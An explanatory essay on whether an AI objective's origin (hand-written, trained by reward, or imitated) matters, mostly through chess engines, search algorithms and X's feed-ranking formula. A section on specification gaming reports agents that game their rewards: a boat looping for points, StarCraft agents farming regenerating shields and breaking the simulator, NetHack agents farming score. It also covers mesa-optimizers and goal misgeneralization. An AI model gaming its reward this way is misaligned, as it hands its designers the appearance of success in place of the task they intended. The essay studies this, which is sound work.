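# Does it matter whether an AI's objective was hand-coded, searched for, or learned from imitation?

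## Where an AI system's goal comes from and how it is pursued

An AI system's objective is the standard that ranks its possible outcomes or actions from better to worse. Sometimes programmers write that standard into the code. Sometimes a training process automatically adjusts the system until it scores well, and the system ends up behaving as though it had such a standard. A system that learns to copy people may also take over their aims. The origin of the objective could matter for safety and law because it may determine whether anyone can inspect the objective, whether it survives a change of circumstances, and who is accountable for damage. Much of the evidence comes from board games, because programmers have built strong chess programs in all three ways, and researchers have compared them and examined how several work internally.

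Suppose White's queen can capture a pawn in a chess game, but Black can then trap the queen three moves later. Three programs would each choose White's move in a different way. A point-counter tries each legal move, adds up the values of the pieces left on the board using a table its programmer typed in (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), and plays the move with the best total, so it takes the pawn. A searcher works through White's moves, Black's replies and the answers to those, reaches positions in which the queen is lost, and plays something else. An imitator plays the move that a person of a given rating would most likely play, so it takes the pawn at a beginner's rating but not at a master's.

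Maia-2 is an imitator of this kind. It is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, that predicts human chess moves at a chosen rating. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones. For each position, only the rating changes while the board and the weights stay the same.

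The three chess programs choose moves in different ways, though a spectator would say that they all want to win and that some are bad at it. The point-counter uses only piece values and has no term for winning. The searcher may use the same values to score positions several moves ahead. The imitator's training counted a move as correct if a person had played it, so losing the queen can be the right answer.

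Nor does a bad move show that the program lacked the means to find a better one. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the numbers inside Maia-2. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time, with hardly any variation across rating settings. The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, 8.2% of its weights, on positions that turned on a given concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. So the information behind the better move was mostly there when the network blundered. (The experiment leaves open how the original network turns that information into a beginner's move.)

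### Origin and pursuit

Asking what an AI system's goal is mixes the question of where its standard of success came from with the question of how it chooses actions. People may have written the standard, training may have selected for it through rewards, or a network may have absorbed it from human examples. To choose an action, the system can run an explicit search, a programmed procedure that generates possible actions, works out their consequences and picks the best by some score. Or it can act by trained reflex, going from the situation to an action in one pass through a network.

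Chess programmers can change how an engine pursues its goal without changing where the goal comes from. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose networks learn from games it plays against itself. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, users can choose among several ways of picking a move. The "classic" setting explores a tree of continuations. The "policyhead" setting, which can use the same network, evaluates one position and returns the move that the network rates highest.

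Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured how much search improves play by entering the same Leela chess network in a tournament with and without it. The network had an Elo rating of 2292 without search and 2858 with a search of 400 simulated continuations per move. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Search also raised the rating of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Leela is based, from 1777 to 2470. In both cases, search made the program much stronger without changing where its goal came from.

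A system can also play well without searching ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a test in which a later Leela network won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using one pass through the network per move.

The opposite experiment keeps the network design and changes the source of the goal. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained essentially the same design on two kinds of games. The network trained on engine self-play aims for the strongest move. It added over 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it to tournament victories over Stockfish, the long-dominant chess engine. Maia-3, trained on human games, aims for the most likely human move. Without any search, it predicts 57.1% of the moves that people make.

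### How training works, and two meanings of "search"

A neural network takes in numbers that describe a situation, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and puts out numbers that describe an answer. The weights are the multipliers. They start out more or less random, and training sets them. To train an imitator, a program feeds the network a position from a human game, and the network gives every move a probability. The program then computes a loss, a number that says how wrong the answer was. The usual choice is

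loss = −log P(the move the person played).

If the network gave that move a probability of 10%, the loss is about 2.3; at 90% it is about 0.1. The program works out which way to nudge each weight to bring the loss down, nudges them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. Ruoss and colleagues did this 10 million times, with 4,096 examples in each batch, to train a chess network with 270 million weights. (Their examples came from an engine and not from people, but the procedure is the same.)

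Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The system acts and receives a reward, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then makes behavior that earned a higher reward more likely. Contributors to Leela run programs that play the engine against itself and upload the games. Servers train a new network on those games, and that network plays the next round.

A game-playing network usually has two outputs, a policy and a value. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, the policy is a probability for each legal move, and the value is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Leela computes the value from separate chances of winning and losing, in the simplest version as Q = W − L, so a position with a 50% chance of a win, 30% of a draw and 20% of a loss gets 0.3. People speak of a policy network and a value network even when, as in Leela, both outputs come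 from the same network. Leela's policy output learns to predict which moves the search favored during self-play, so the probabilities it gives without searching partly summarize the results of earlier searches.

Saying that an engine's goal was "searched for" is ambiguous, because learning algorithms and planning algorithms both search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts both as optimizers for that reason. A learning algorithm searches through possible weights before anyone uses the system and produces a network, while a planning algorithm searches through possible moves afresh each turn and produces a move. The two have different consequences, so it is clearer to call the first "training" and the second "explicit search". Training might also produce a network that looks ahead internally although nobody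 programmed it to, which is learned search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer if it searches for outputs that do well on an objective represented inside it.

### Scores that stay and rewards that go

The point-counter can't choose a move without its piece table. The table is an evaluation function, a rule that scores positions and that the program consults while it runs. Leela, however, would play exactly the same if the reward were deleted from its training code after training. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "base objective" for the loss or reward by which training selects a model, and they point out that the finished system's output no longer depends on it. They distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap, for example, is optimized to keep water in but doesn't optimize for anything itself.

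The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further. It argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and concludes that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward itself as their main end. The way training works supports the first claim better than the second. A reward that is no longer present cannot steer an agent, but the network could still have learned to represent reward and aim at it.

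Leela with its search switched on falls between the two cases. It no longer receives a reward, but its value output, which was trained to predict game results, supplies a score at every step. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the search takes the result from the hand-coded rules of chess.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a chess network to reproduce the winning chances that Stockfish 16 assigned to moves, so the goal of winning was only implied. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games. Describing it as wanting to win works well until a win is close. The training data gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, whether it took three moves or five. Because the network also keeps no memory of its previous move, it could switch between winning plans without finishing either, and it sometimes drew or even lost as a result. The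 researchers worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move once the top five options all had winning chances above 99%.

### Where real systems fall

| System | Origin of the standard | Pursuit at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Older Stockfish | Written by experts as scores for chess concepts, then tuned in test games | Explicit search |
| Current Stockfish | Learned by a network from positions that a Leela network scored | Explicit search |
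| Leela Chess Zero | Selected by reward in games against itself | Explicit search, which users can switch off |
| Maia | Absorbed from human games | Trained reflex |
| Chess network without search | Copied from Stockfish 16's estimates | Trained reflex, applied once to each legal move |
| Chat assistant | Absorbed largely from human text, then adjusted toward a written document | Trained reflex, often with reasoning written out first |

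Few of these systems use only one method. Stockfish, for example, kept its search when it changed its evaluation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the handcrafted and neural versions both assign a value to a position, which the search uses to find the best move. Stockfish 16.1 removed the handcrafted version. For version 19, the Stockfish team used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions. Today's Stockfish therefore combines a hand-programmed search with an evaluation that derives indirectly from the rewards used to train Leela.

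The searchless network learned indirectly from human chess heuristics. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish 16's evaluation network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on those heuristics. Stockfish 16 refined its network's scores through search, and the searchless network learned to copy the results. It would be hard to say at which step the goal stopped being hand-written.

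Chat assistants' objectives have the most mixed origins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes initial training on internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, followed by substantial further training toward the values in a document the company calls a constitution. Anthropic also pays crowd workers to choose between answers. One network therefore combines imitation, a written standard and selection by people's preferences. The constitution is written in plain English, but unlike a piece table, it is not a rule the program must look up before it can act.

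### Three tests

A system's goal is readable if someone who can inspect everything inside the system can correctly predict which of two options it will rank higher, in cases where they have not seen it choose, and can point to the part that makes those predictions correct. The goal is unreadable if the best they can do is run the system and watch. A table of piece values is easily readable. Reading the training objective does not count, since the finished system may not contain it, and neither does guessing from past behavior. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system's behavior appears to serve its behavioral objective, and they note that arguably even a brick has one.

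*Does the goal hold off-distribution*, that is, in situations unlike those seen in training? Hubinger and colleagues imagine a program that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards there, but a new maze with a blue door and some red objects can show which goal the program learned. If it goes to the blue door, the goal has held. If it steers efficiently to a red object, the goal has failed. If it bumps into walls, it has lost its skill, and the test gives no evidence about its goal. A hand-written objective may have no training examples, so the equivalent test is a situation its designers did not have in mind. In each case, the standard is what the builders intended, so a program built to imitate beginner chess players passes if it gives away its queen in an unfamiliar position, as a beginner would.

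*Who answers for the harm?* A system passes if, for a given injury, some person or organization could have prevented it, had reason to foresee it, and has to explain or pay. It fails if nobody meets these conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Stockfish's mistakes at chess injure no one, but the way it is built shows how such a gap could arise elsewhere. One team writes the search, another project's network scores the positions, and that network learned from games that no person played. The law can settle part of the matter by naming someone. Anthropic's document, for example, identifies Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. An injured person then knows where to send a claim, but not whether anyone there could have foreseen the injury.

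## Goals written by hand: evaluation functions and reward formulas

Before neural networks took over, chess programmers wrote an engine's standard of success as a weighted sum. They chose features of a position that a program can count, gave each one a weight, and added up the products:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a count taken from the board, and each w is the value in pawns of one unit of that count. A positive score favors White.

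Suppose White has won a knight for a pawn. In return, White has eight fewer legal moves than Black, and two black pieces are attacking squares next to White's king. With made-up weights of a plausible size, the sum looks like this:

| Term | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | One knight up, one pawn down | 3 and 1 | +2.0 |
| Mobility | 8 fewer legal moves | 0.05 per move | −0.4 |
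| King safety | 2 attackers | 0.3 per attacker | −0.6 |
| Total | | | +1.0 |

White is ahead by the equivalent of one pawn. A programmer who thinks the engine takes too many risks with its king can double the king-safety weight to 0.6 per attacker. White's king-safety penalty then rises to 1.2, and the total drops to +0.4.

The edit matters when the program has to choose between lines of play. If another line leads to a quiet position that scores +0.7, the program wins the knight under the original weights but chooses the quiet position under the doubled weight. The formula is about as readable as an objective can be, since anyone who has it can work out, without running the program, that the preference flips when the king-safety weight passes 0.45.

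### What a readable formula leaves out

Material, mobility and king safety usually go with winning, but a position can score well on them without being a win. By the usual piece values, a king and two knights are six pawns ahead of a lone king, yet they cannot force checkmate. Unless the programmer knows this and adds an exception by hand, the engine may trade into a draw because the score looks good.

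The weights also reflect programmers' beliefs less than they appear to. Stockfish's developers tune their engine with Fishtest, a system that plays one version against another over thousands of games on volunteers' computers. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023) reproduces a July 2023 test in which the changed version won 24,916 of 100,000 games, lost 25,592 and drew the rest. The result put it at 2.35 Elo points weaker, give or take 1.1, a difference too small to see by watching games. If a king-safety weight is 0.3 after tuning like this, the reason may simply be that 0.3 won slightly more often than 0.28 alongside the engine's other weights and search at the time, so a reader may learn nothing from the number about why kings need protecting.

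Even someone who knows the evaluation formula would have to run the whole search to predict the engine's move. The engine applies the formula to positions many moves ahead, which it reaches by alpha-beta search, a way of exploring moves and replies that skips lines that cannot affect the choice. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (Soszynski, 2023), one user posted an analysis in which a Stockfish variant went through 234 million positions in 38 seconds. A person could check the arithmetic at any one of those positions and, after the search, could follow the engine's preferred line to its end and itemize the score there.

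So the formula is readable as a ranking of positions, and much less so as a forecast of play.

### How Stockfish gave up its written evaluation

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a second way of scoring positions, a small neural network called an NNUE. The design was first used in programs that play shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs are basic facts such as which piece stands on which square, with no term for king safety or mobility. A typical chess move changes only one or two of those facts, so the program can update only part of the network's calculation. That makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor inside a search that calls it millions of times. The engine searched only about half as many positions per second as before, but it played much better.

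According to Stockfish's announcement, the network was first trained on evaluations of millions of positions "at moderate search depth". For each position, the engine looked some moves ahead and recorded a score, and the network learned to estimate that score without looking ahead. This helps explain how the network could outplay the formula used to produce those scores, since the formula alone scored a position as it stood.

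According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish 14, released in July 2021, improved partly because it was trained on billions of positions from the Leela Chess Zero team. Leela learns from self-play, so its scores aren't based on an expert's list of chess concepts.

When the network was announced, it had gained more than 80 Elo points on Fishtest. According to the project's later documentation, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo points behind, a gap at which the stronger side would expect to score roughly 81% of the game points.

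The developers kept the old evaluation for five releases anyway, frozen, in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. It didn't. By 2023 the engine used it only where one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough score would do. The developers' note on the deletion called it "probably the best of its class" and said that it took up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code. Taking it out cost about 2 Elo. (The 250-point figure compares the two evaluations. The 2 points are what the engine lost when the written one gave up its last small job.)

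Sources disagree about which Stockfish release dropped the hand-written evaluation formula. The Chess Programming Wiki names Stockfish 16, which came out on June 30, 2023. But the developers removed the formula on July 11, and Stockfish's release notes list the removal under version 16.1. According to the same notes, the "Use NNUE" setting was removed because it no longer had any effect, and a second, smaller network now scores the easily decided positions, which had been the formula's last remaining use.

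Some users were unhappy. In the thread Soszynski had opened, a user who signed as Andrea and develops a Stockfish derivative called ShashChess argued that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched the ideas in strategy books. A developer could switch them on or off to imitate a player who, say, neglects king safety, but Stockfish's own handicap mode only makes random errors, more of them at lower levels. Andrea called the network a "blackbox", a combination of thousands of factors and weights, "both unknown". In the same thread, syzygy (2023) replied that the removal was understandable because the classical evaluation was a lot of code.

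Andrea is right about the loss but not quite right about its cause. The network's weights are known, since anyone can download the file and read them, but none of them stands for king safety, so nobody can find that term and double it. The dispute was also about what the engine is for. If only strength matters, deleting a quarter of the code was an easy decision, because that code added only 2 Elo. But people who wanted to learn chess from the engine, or to play against a believable beginner, got something from those terms that Fishtest doesn't measure.

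Another user in the thread showed that the evaluation can affect the choice of move by running two Stockfish variants with the same search on one position. The variant with the older mix of formula and network captured a knight with the queen and rated White as losing, at −2.85. The variant that used only networks moved a rook and rated the game as level. This was a single position that the user had picked to make a point.

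### Rewards that people write for training only

People also write objectives that the system itself never reads, such as the rewards in reinforcement learning. A reward can be as short and clear as a table of piece values, but a system can still score well on it in a way its designers did not want. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. One of the older accounts concerns CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players get points for hitting targets along the course. Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent with the game's score as its reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race.

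The agent found a lagoon off the main course where three targets reappear shortly after a boat knocks them over. It learned to circle there, timing each lap to hit the targets as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players achieved, and it did not need to finish the course to get it.

The other case comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit in the trained army is a separate agent, and the agents have to coordinate to defeat the enemy. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents when the enemy lost hit points or shield points. Units of one enemy race, the Protoss, regain their shields over time. The agents learned to shoot the shields down, wait for them to recover, and shoot them down again, even when the agents could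 have defeated the enemy.

Suppose, for example, that an enemy has 100 hit points and a regenerating shield of 50 points, and that each point of damage earns a reward of 1. Killing the enemy outright earns 150 and ends the reward. Stripping the shield ten times earns 500 and leaves the enemy alive to earn more from. The designers wanted the agent to win but rewarded it for damage, which leads to the same behavior against any enemy that doesn't heal.

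Neither reward is hard to read, but a person who had read "points for targets" would not have predicted the circling without also knowing about the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues say that with a slightly different layout of targets, the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles. The written objective would have been the same. As in chess, a reader needs to know both the formula and the world it applies to, and the world is usually harder to survey.

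Agents often win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone, so designers reward damage or points instead. In the dungeon game NetHack, players must fetch an amulet from the bottom and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect when a player has done this, but learning agents manage it so rarely that researchers commonly reward the game's score, which counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters.

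Dharna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learner, since the agents were maximizing the only feedback they had. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the training reward is right but the system learns a different goal. Blaming the reward suggests writing a better one, which sometimes works. When Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in Pokémon Red for seeing new screens, it stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new ones. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. But in StarCraft, after the researchers fixed the shield exploit, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

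Correcting a reward is also slower than correcting an evaluation function. A chess programmer who doubles the king-safety weight changes how the engine chooses its next move. Rewriting the CoastRunners reward after training would not change the agent's behavior until someone retrained it.

Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often rewards go wrong in this way. The people who wrote the rewards in these cases were experts who could read every line, and they usually found the flaw by watching what the system did.

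### A written formula over learned predictions

Outside games, written and learned parts often sit in the same line of code. The social network X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts for each user's "For You" feed with a formula that looks much like a classical chess evaluation:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability that this user will take it)

Twitter first published its ranking code in March 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explained at the time, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, that each term in the ranking formula is a prediction about one user and one post. Landian News's *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights after an early revision: 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet, 12.0 for a visit to a profile and 13.5 for a reply. The revision may explain why the NYU center had counted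 a reply as worth 27 retweets rather than 13.5.

The code X released in May 2026 uses the same kind of sum (X, 2026). A neural network based on the Grok language model takes in what a user has recently liked, replied to and shared. For each candidate post, it estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. The code multiplies each estimate by a weight, which is negative for hostile actions. A larger release in August also included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists a like at 0.5, a reply at 5, copying the link at 20 and a report at −234.

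Here is how two posts might fare with one user, using three of the August weights and invented probabilities:

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.127 | | 0.178 |

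Post B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like post A and half as likely to report it. An employee who thinks the feed favors arguments could cut the reply weight from 5 to 2. Post A would then rank first, with a score of 0.097 to post B's 0.058. This is the same kind of edit as the one to king safety, and just as easy to trace.

But the order can also change without anyone editing the formula. Suppose the company retrains the network on newer data, and the estimated chance that this user will reply to post B falls from 4% to 2%. Post B's score drops to 0.078, and post A ranks above it again. People wrote the list of actions, the signs and the weights, but the network learned to estimate the probabilities. Reading the code won't show why it gives this user a 2% chance of replying to post B.

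X's documentation says the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That describes the network's inputs: the network learns which parts of a user's history matter. Much of what happens to its output is still set by hand. The code that JOPR describes multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow its author. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. When the user and the author follow each other, the reply weight for the author's original posts rises from 5 to 20. Each of these numbers reflects somebody's decision about what the feed should contain, and an outsider can at least name the company that made it, whether or not a court would hold that company liable.

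The weights are still easy to misread. JOPR explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will report the post, which is normally tiny, and doesn't count reports or likes that have already happened. Many people therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, so a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. The figure of −234 therefore combines a judgment about how bad a report is with a correction for how seldom people make one, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

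A single weight also means little without the others, because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking. Doubling every weight would leave all posts in the same order. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* tracks the weight for a user marking a post as "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in December. The first two changes each made the penalty exactly 10% larger, which looks like hand adjustment. Mick reads the series as a rising penalty, but the weight of a like also rose over the same months, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from 86 likes to 79, although it rose relative to the weight for copying a link, which stayed at 20.

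Publishing a ranking formula doesn't fully reveal how a platform works. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out that platforms change their ranking weights often, and that Twitter's published file had changed once soon after its release. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said that X's January 2026 code wasn't open in a way that would help anyone understand how the platform works. The August release addressed part of that criticism by adding the weights. Outsiders still can't confirm that X runs the published code, and even if it does, they lack the user data from which the predictions are made.

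Clicks and replies are proxies for a user's interests, roughly as material is a proxy for winning at chess. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest. An angry reply and a friendly one can both count as replies. Whether this is specification gaming depends on what X wanted. If X wanted to show people posts they value, the formula has gone wrong much as the CoastRunners score did. If it wanted replies, the formula is working, and the complaint is about the goal.

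Users can also exploit the formula by writing posts that fish for replies. X has responded by adding more rules. According to Mick, in November 2026 it introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. Under X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to such posts do not count toward their ranking. A model based on Grok assigns the label, so the new hand-written rule depends on another learned model. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because the public code omits the final switch that would turn it on.

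## Explicit search: what it does to the goal it is given

X's formula scores each candidate post once, whereas a chess engine that uses explicit search spends most of its computing time evaluating positions that have not arisen yet.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the combination of search and an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, also combined the two.

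### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The oldest search rule is minimax. A high score favors White and a low one favors Black, so the program assumes that each side will pick the move that is best for itself. The value of a position is then

- the evaluation function's score, if the search has reached its depth limit;
- the highest value among the positions one move later, if it is White's turn;
- the lowest value among those positions, if it is Black's turn.

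Suppose White can choose between moves A and B. After A, Black has two replies, one leading to a score of +3 and the other to +6. Black will choose +3, so A is worth +3. After B, the first reply the program looks at leads to +2. The program can skip Black's other replies to B, because Black can already hold White to +2 there and White can get +3 by playing A.

Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree. The program tracks the best score each side is already sure of (alpha for White, beta for Black) and drops a line as soon as one player would avoid it. It reaches the same answer as it would without the shortcut, but much faster.

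The speedup depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking six half-moves ahead (three moves by each player) leads to 729 million final positions. Alpha-beta would have to score only about 54,000 of them if the program always tried the best move first, but all of them with the worst order. Engines therefore search one half-move deep, then two, then three, and start each new round with the moves that came out best in the previous one. The shallow searches add little work, Plaat explains, because each extra level multiplies the number of positions to search.

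### The horizon effect

Every search has to stop somewhere, and it may stop at a position that looks good just before a loss. Suppose White's queen can take a pawn that another pawn defends. A search one half-move deep stops after the capture and counts +1. A search two half-moves deep includes the recapture, in which White loses a queen worth 9, so the total is 1 − 9 = −8. Both searches use the same table of piece values, which has no term for threats. The second half-move of search makes up for that omission.

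Programmers call this the horizon effect, because the damage lies just beyond the point where the search stops. Engines handle the simplest cases by searching until an exchange is finished. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish did this at the time. Its written evaluation formula was considered accurate only in "quiet" positions, with no unresolved captures or checks. Stockfish therefore ran an extra search to play those out before applying the formula, which would save the queen.

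It would not help against a slower threat. Suppose Black has trapped White's bishop, worth 3, and will win it within four half-moves after any ordinary move. A search of that depth scores each of those moves at −3. But White can also push a pawn that Black has to capture at once, which delays the loss by two half-moves. The search then stops before the bishop falls, so it scores the pawn push at −1. The program gives up the pawn, loses the bishop anyway, and ends up at −4.

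In this example, looking ahead makes the program play worse because the search picks the line with the best score, and that score is wrong. Something similar happened with the CoastRunners boat, but there the learner found the flaw over many training games, whereas a search can find one while choosing a single move.

The goal of a search comes entirely from the scores it is given. If a programmer multiplied every score by −1, the same code would look for ways to lose the queen. Engines also build in assumptions about which lines are worth following, and these affect what the program finds without changing the goal. One that Silver and colleagues mention, null-move pruning, assumes that passing would be worse than any real move, so programmers have to switch it off in the rare positions where having to move is a disadvantage.

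Search also corrects only errors that show up within the tree. If a programmer sets the value of a knight one pawn too low, the engine will trade knights for too little. A deeper search fixes this only in positions where it reaches far enough to find that losing the knight leads to the loss of something else the table counts, such as a rook.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Go was much harder than chess for minimax. Plaat recalls that generations of programmers had learned to check every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, instead sampled some moves and deliberately left others out. Early versions judged a position by playing many random games from it to the end and counting the wins. These estimates were noisy, but each was based on finished games scored by the rules of Go.

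According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the method reached amateur level and then stalled. DeepMind's AlphaGo passed that level in 2016 by adding learned policy and value networks. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, and later AlphaZero and Leela, replaced the random games with the network's estimate of the result.

These programs build their tree one position at a time. For every move in the tree, Leela Chess Zero stores the probability P that the policy network gave it, the number of visits N it has received, and the average evaluation Q of the positions searched after it. Each visit has four steps:

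1. *Selection.* Starting from the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest Q + U, and repeats this until it leaves the existing tree. U is a bonus for moves it has seldom tried:

   U = c × P × √(visits to the parent position) / (1 + N)

2. *Expansion.* The program adds the new position to the tree.
3. *Evaluation.* The network estimates the result from that position and gives a probability for each move. If the game is over, the rules supply the result instead.
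4. *Backup.* The program carries the estimate back along the path to the start, adds 1 to each N and updates each Q. It flips the sign at every other level, because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The constant c sets how much the program explores. Here is how the choice might look with c = 1.5 after 100 visits:

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
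| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| B | 0.10 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| C | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.173 | 0.273 |

The next visit goes to B, which has done well in its few visits so far. Suppose the network now finds a strong reply for the opponent and rates the new position at −0.65. B's average drops from 0.25 to 0.10 and its total to about 0.315, so the following visit goes to A. When time runs out, Leela plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, since a high average over five visits may be unreliable.

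In a 100-game match in 2017, AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish 8, and didn't lose a game. Silver and colleagues suggest this is partly because AlphaZero averages the scores of the positions it searches. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly, and minimax tends to carry the biggest error to the top of the search tree, while averaging tends to cancel errors out. If a network wrongly scores one level position in a thousand as a certain win, the average moves by only a thousandth.

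This works only if the errors point in different directions. If the network overrates all thousand positions for the same reason, the average is as wrong as the individual scores. (Averaging also isn't the only way to use a learned evaluation, as Stockfish now runs its own network inside an alpha-beta search.)

### How the search trains the network

AlphaZero learns from games against itself, making 800 visits before each move. For every position, it records the share of visits that each move received, written π, and once the game is over it adds the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The loss compares these records with the network's move probabilities p and its predicted result v:

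loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small charge for large weights

In the example above, the policy gave the three moves 60%, 10% and 30%, and the search gave them 70%, 5% and 25% of its visits. Training pushes the policy toward the search's percentages. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, which counts as 1, the squared error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe the same training setup for Leela in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

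The loop improves the network because looking ahead usually finds slightly better moves than the network's first guess. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) notes that each new batch of games is therefore a little better than the ones already in the training pool, which it gradually replaces. The next network starts from better guesses, so its searches find even better moves. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and played 44 million games in nine hours, using more than 5,000 specialized processors.

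The written goal enters this process only through z, and even there the designers had to make choices. AlphaGo Zero learned to predict the chance of winning, because its designers assumed that every game of Go has a winner, while AlphaZero had to allow for draws. AlphaZero's designers also counted any chess game that ran past a maximum length as a draw.

After training, the value network estimates which side tended to win from similar positions in games between near-copies of the same program. The reliability of that estimate depends on which positions came up in those games.

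### What a search record shows

To show how it chose a move, an engine can print its principal line, the sequence of moves it predicts for both sides. An engine that uses Monte Carlo tree search can also print visit counts, which show how much of the search went to each move, and a score for each position at the edge of the tree. As with the handcrafted Stockfish, a person can follow the principal line to its end to see what the engine is aiming for.

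It is also possible to keep the whole tree. Plaat estimates that a program searching 100,000 positions per second would need 1.8 gigabytes to store a three-minute search, which fits on a phone. Reading the tree is much harder than storing it. At the speeds in the 2017 match, with a minute for each move, AlphaZero would have examined up to 4.8 million positions before moving. Someone who spent one second on each would need 55 days, or 133 years for Stockfish's tree.

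Even a patient reader would learn less from the search record than they might expect. Alpha-beta pruning often leaves no exact score for the moves it rejects. In the earlier example, the record shows that move B is worth at most +2, but not whether it is slightly worse than A or loses at once. In Monte Carlo tree search, a move may have few visits either because it turned out badly or because the policy network gave it a low probability.

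The larger problem is that a record of what happened in millions of positions doesn't explain why a move is good. An explanation, such as "the bishop has no safe square", would have to be short enough to understand and cover positions the search didn't visit. If the evaluation is a written formula, the reader can at least build such an explanation from its terms, but a network gives only a number for each of the millions of positions where the search tree ends.

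In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, AlphaGo made a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who was there for DeepMind, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant. A high score in the search record would have shown that the program rated the move well, but not why, and such scores can be wrong.

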